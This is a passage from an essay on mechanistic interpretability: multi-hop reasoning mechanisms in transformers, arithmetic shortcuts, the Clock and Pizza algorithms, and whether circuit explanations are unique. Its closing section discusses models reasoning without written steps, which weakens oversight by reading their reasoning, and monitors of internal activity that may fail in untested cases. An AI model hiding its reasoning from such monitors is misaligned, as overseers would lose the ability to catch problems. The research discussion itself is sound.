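steps in a single pass. With the most favourable order of facts, it could complete

$$\frac{3^{11}-1}{2}=88{,}573.$$

The ten-hop result is consistent with these much larger numbers, because the test stopped at ten hops and a perfect score gives only a lower limit on what GPT-6 Astra can do. In the format of the jumbled-facts task, a chain of 2,047 facts would take 4,095 tokens, and one of 88,573 facts would take 177,147. The time horizons in minutes can't be compared with these numbers, because there is no way to convert a student's 40 minutes into a number of reasoning steps.

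Even a clear failure at, say, 100 steps would leave both limits standing. The lower one states what a transformer can do with suitable weights, and the weights in the proof by Qin and colleagues require enormous vectors. By their formula, 12 layers and 4,095 input tokens need at least

$$2\,(4{,}095+1)\,(3^{12}+1)\approx 4.4\ \text{billion}$$

coordinates for every symbol in the vocabulary. No existing model comes anywhere near this. The upper limit is a ceiling, so only a model that goes *beyond* it could refute it.

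A failure would not refute the mechanism either. A model could match tokens and merge facts exactly as the rules describe but stop after a few steps because its training rarely rewarded more, since ordinary text seldom requires a long chain of look-ups to predict the next word. Gemma-2-9B also takes 12 layers, from 19 to 30, to search for one rule and one given, which a small trained network can do in three.

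The success at ten hops also doesn't show which mechanism the model uses. Ten steps would take 11 layers with serial reasoning and five with the propagation rules, and a large language model has more than enough layers for either. If GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, $L$ also has to count every repetition of a layer, so the number of stored layers would understate its depth.

Measuring how many steps a model has completed after each layer would be more useful. That number should rise by one per layer if the model reasons serially, and roughly double per layer if it reasons by merging. Researchers could adapt Vompa and Tammet's method of decoding the answer layer by layer to measure this in a large model with public weights.

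### Which parts of the rules have counterparts

Token matching is the part of the propagation rules with the best support in pretrained models. The rule-locating heads appear to connect the R in the question with the R in a rule, and the symbol abstraction heads connect two copies of the same word. Both results were tested with interventions, unlike the earlier measurements in Phi-3.

The pairing of tokens by position has no clear counterpart yet in pretrained language models. In ordinary text, a fact is a phrase or sentence of varying length, so joining odd and even positions would not work. Some earlier layer must combine the parts of "P or Q implies R" before a head can reach the premises through R. The circuit that Hong and colleagues identified begins at the question and does not include this stage.

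Of the propagation rules, the copying rule fits pretrained models worst. Under that rule, a match transfers everything that the other position holds. Symbol abstraction heads instead pass on a word's place and drop most of its identity. The retrieval heads then match on a role instead of a token, and the rule-moving heads attend to the question regardless of its content. Pretrained models evidently copy selectively, which the rules do not describe. Selective copying would also keep a position from filling up with irrelevant tokens, the problem that makes the theoretical construction so wide.

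It is still unclear whether pretrained language models reason in parallel, with many positions joining facts at once. Hong and colleagues describe Gemma-2-27B as more parallel than the 9B model, but they mean that several of its heads feed the output separately. The benefit from counting tokens suggests that extra positions are useful, but it doesn't show what happens at those positions.

None of these studies tests how a large model's reach grows with depth, or whether the causal mask makes some orders of facts harder than others. The prediction about order is hard to test through accuracy, because a deep model can follow a short chain serially whatever order the facts come in. It could be tested by examining the model's internals.

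A probe applied to Llama3-70B before the question appears could test whether the position for C→D collects tokens from neighbouring facts only when those facts came before it. Replacing E, as in the test for the small models, would then show whether Llama3-70B uses these tokens.

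## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

If Llama3-70B passed such a test, the result would support the propagation rules, but another account might fit it equally well. This is because different networks can compute the same answers in different ways, and a single network can fit several descriptions.

Suppose a model is given the facts B→C, E→F and A→B and has to find the token two steps from A, which is C. The model could follow the facts forward, from A to B to C. It could also work backwards from the possible answers, since C leads back through B to A, while F leads back only to E. Or it could ignore the query token, find the one token that ends one fact and starts another (B), and output whatever B leads to. This statistical cue works whenever the input contains only one two-step chain.

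Extra facts separate the three methods:

| Method | Original facts | With F→G added | With D→C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from A | C | C | C |
| Backward, one parent at a time | C | C | unreliable, because C has two parents |
| Statistical cue | C | C or G | C |

The original facts also fit two descriptions of the same attention head. If the head moves B to the last position, it may be selecting B because A leads to it or because B ends one fact and starts another. Swapping the head's output between inputs would not distinguish the two descriptions, because the head carries B in both.

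### A shortcut in arithmetic

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on chains of one to five additions or subtractions, such as a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b. The models had to give the final value, here c, immediately. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrapped around after 22.

When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model scored 100% on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Activation patching suggested that it computed one result at a time and passed it on in deeper layers. Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the second result the same. After the second step, patching had much less effect than when the result changed, which makes sense if the model passes on only the result. The model also failed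 completely when each token could attend only to the six tokens of its own equation, and recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation.

A model trained on shuffled equations did much worse, solving about 40% of five-step problems. It had apparently learned to chain the numbers together. In the example, 6+2−3+4 gives the right answer, 9, without working out a or b. If the middle equation is b=3−a, the numbers and signs are the same, but the right answer is 22. The shortcut fails when an equation subtracts a variable. The table shows percent accuracy on randomly ordered problems, where guessing would give about 4%.

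| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 73 | 26 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 23 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 5 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems have no such step. By these figures, those problems supply more than four fifths of the model's correct answers, which the overall score does not show. Subtracting a variable made little difference to the model trained on ordered equations, so the operation is not too hard in itself.

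This is the arithmetic study that Pan and colleagues describe in their survey. Contrary to their account, it was the model trained on shuffled premises that used the shortcut, and premise order hardly affected its accuracy. Training on shuffled premises therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reason step by step.

Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in four large language models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such equations. This fits number chaining, but accuracy results alone don't rule out that the model computes every intermediate result and is bad at subtracting one it hasn't written down.

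Models can also take shortcuts with facts stored in their weights. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, taught models a→b and b→c separately, then gave them a and asked for c. The models could do this only after training that also mapped b to itself. But a one-layer network with uniform attention could also do it by linking a directly to c. As the researchers added more relations, GPT-2's accuracy fell along with the simple network's, which they take as a sign that GPT-2 uses a similar shortcut. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same problems can be hard for two different methods.

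### Two algorithms for the same sum

In the arithmetic study, the two models differed in accuracy. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found different algorithms in networks that all added two numbers modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock.

The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two points. The *Pizza* algorithm averages the points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that point. For inputs $a$ and $b$, they give a possible answer $c$ the scores

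$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are normally highest when $c$ equals $a+b$. The extra factor makes the Pizza scores small when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The networks compensated by combining several circles with different spacings.

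The extra factor makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues found that the score of the correct answer depended strongly on $a-b$ in a network whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant, but not in a standard transformer. When they isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can therefore explain much of the variation, and without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula might have looked like a good but incomplete explanation.

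Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention mechanism each network kept. Networks with little of it mostly learned Pizza, and those with more learned Clock. The switching point also depended on network width. Some networks may have combined the two. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer used circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues don't explain most of the methods the other networks used.

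This is a problem for the premise that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) calls this premise fundamental to the field. But whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Similarly, serial reasoning and merging are the same if the description is only "combine facts that share a token", but they differ once it includes the layers and positions where this happens.

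### Attention patterns that reveal little

Two networks can also do the same task with very different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied balanced brackets, such as [()], with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. The network has to predict the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent unclosed bracket, so we might expect the network to attend to that unclosed bracket.

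Wen and colleagues prove that a suitable two-layer transformer can predict the next bracket in a sequence even if its attention is uniform. The contributions from each completed pair of brackets cancel out, leaving only those from brackets that are still open, which the feedforward network can use to make the prediction. Trained networks with uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their second-layer patterns on the same input. The average was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the networks were at least 97% accurate on sequences like those in training. Strong constraints on a network can remove much of this variety. When Wen and colleagues fixed the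 first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24.

These networks' accuracy on much longer sequences was far from optimal, so they had not all learned a perfect algorithm. Some of the variety may therefore reflect different imperfect solutions. Even so, the results weaken any argument that relies mainly on attention patterns, such as the case for pointer doubling in k-hop induction.

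Wen and colleagues also prove that two networks that compute different things can contain the same weight matrix. This objection applies less to the buffer mechanism's kernels because they combine matrices from different layers, but they still leave out the feedforward networks.

### Many descriptions of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual tests leave only one explanation of a single network. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

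One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then accept either.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that gave all the right answers by themselves. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 different ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement each one. They counted a match only if replacing the network's internal values had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total.

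No network had just one circuit reading, and the problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and networks rose from 8 to 3,700.

But XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so different gates often give the same values on all of them. Richer tasks provide more ways to tell rival explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although it levelled off after about four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The large counts from XOR don't carry over directly to language models, but a more realistic task doesn't by itself rule out multiple explanations.

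### Different circuits, same computation?

Some of these explanations may differ only in unimportant details. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. An automatic method extracted 75 circuits using inputs with common, less common or rare tokens.

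Circuits found with different groups of tokens had different connections, but they also worked on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states from inputs with common tokens and inputs with rare tokens were also interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method returns one of many equivalent circuits for the same computation.

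To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to either copy from the input or give a memorized answer, depending on a cue. Removing components had already shown that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and in those six the tests found differences in both circuits and behaviour.

This is the best answer so far to the argument from many circuits, but it is only partial. It shows that different circuits can implement the same algorithm, though in the case of Clock and Pizza the algorithms differ too. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, which is where serial reasoning and merging differ.

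Other results from 2026 are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices made when extracting a circuit and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the input tokens, so the two results are compatible. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative sets were often sufficient when a model was unsure of its answer, but less often when it was confident. This suggests concentrating on inputs that a model answers confidently.

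### Do interventions rule out the alternatives?

Interventions can exclude rival explanations only if the rivals predict different results. In the XOR network, both algorithms passed a demanding intervention test. Interventions also depend on assumptions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three for activation patching: that the components under study account for all the routes to the answer, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. If patching activates a dormant route, it can reveal a way the network *could* compute the answer but normally doesn't.

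Another reply is that when a rule predicts failures in advance, a rival is unlikely to make the same predictions by accident. This strongly favours the propagation rules, because any rival has to explain why four-step accuracy is higher for favourable fact orders than for unfavourable ones. Number chaining does not predict this difference, but the earlier version of the rules does, so the ordering experiment supports a family of accounts rather than a single one.

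A description can also be useful without being the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that involve different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to know which orderings of the facts a small model will fail on can use either version of the rules.

This reply works as long as the rival descriptions agree about the cases that matter. In the two-step example, the statistical cue works as well as forward reasoning on the original facts, but it fails when a second chain is added. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that did equally well on ordinary bracket sequences. Their accuracies differed on sequences about 16 times as long, and the networks in which completed pairs cancelled more fully tended to do better. A description that is good enough for familiar inputs may therefore be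 unreliable for others.

### Separating serial reasoning from merging

A decisive test needs a case where the rivals disagree. Consider a four-layer model that takes three steps from A in B C A B C D A. Serial reasoning and merging both predict the answer D, but by different routes. After odd-even pairing in the first layer, they continue as follows:

| Layer | Serial reasoning | Merging |
|---|---|---|
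| Second | last position receives B | last position receives B; position 6, which holds C and D, receives B from position 2 |
| Third | last position receives C from position 2 | last position matches B at position 6 and receives C and D |
| Fourth | last position receives D from position 6 | last position already holds D |

Removing the fourth-layer attention link from position 6 to the last position takes away a serial model's only source of D, so it should fail. A model that merges should still answer correctly, because it received D one layer earlier.

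By itself, a correct answer after this removal could just mean that the model uses a shortcut. Removing the link from position 2 to position 6 in the second layer provides a check:

| Link removed | Serial reasoning | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Position 6 to last position, fourth layer | wrong | D |
| Position 2 to position 6, second layer | D | D |
| Both | wrong | wrong |

Without the second-layer link, the last position receives only C in the third layer. Under the propagation rules, it can still match C at position 6 in the fourth layer and receive D. The model should therefore still reach the answer if either link is removed, but not if both are. Qin and colleagues removed one connection at a time, so their method would not have marked either link as critical.

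If removing the second-layer link alone made the model fail, this would suggest that the model merges facts but cannot use its last layer as a backup. If the model still succeeded after the double removal, neither account would be right. The inputs should also contain other facts, so that the model can't find D just by locating the end of the chain.

Researchers should write down these predictions before running the test. Otherwise they can easily explain an unexpected result by adding a backup route afterwards. They should also remove some links that neither account uses, to check that removing links doesn't damage the model in general.

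One trained model is not enough, since small changes in training can lead to a different algorithm. Even if ten independently trained models all showed the serial pattern, up to about a quarter of such models could still work differently, at 95% confidence. With 40 models, the limit would be about 7%. These figures apply only to models trained in the same way.

Finally, the results should include how much each account leaves unexplained. A simple measure would be the number of inputs on which all three predictions hold, and the change in D's score would give a finer one. Scores also depend on the scoring method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from a circuit's components instead of only the connections in the circuit, its apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points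 out that causal abstraction, a formal standard for matching a network to an algorithm, gives only a yes-or-no verdict and so cannot grade partial explanations. Causal scrubbing gives a percentage, but that figure needs a rival account for comparison.

### The retreat from complete explanations

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand all of a neural network's mechanisms by breaking the network into understandable parts. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is working better.

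The change is partly because models are getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. The team is therefore developing monitors that examine internal activity directly. It is also investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour and continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

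Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Neither change shows whether a complete explanation is possible, especially for a three-layer network trained on one task. A partial description may be enough for monitoring if it gives reliable warnings. But a monitor has to work in situations its developers have not tested, where two descriptions that fit all the existing evidence may make different predictions.
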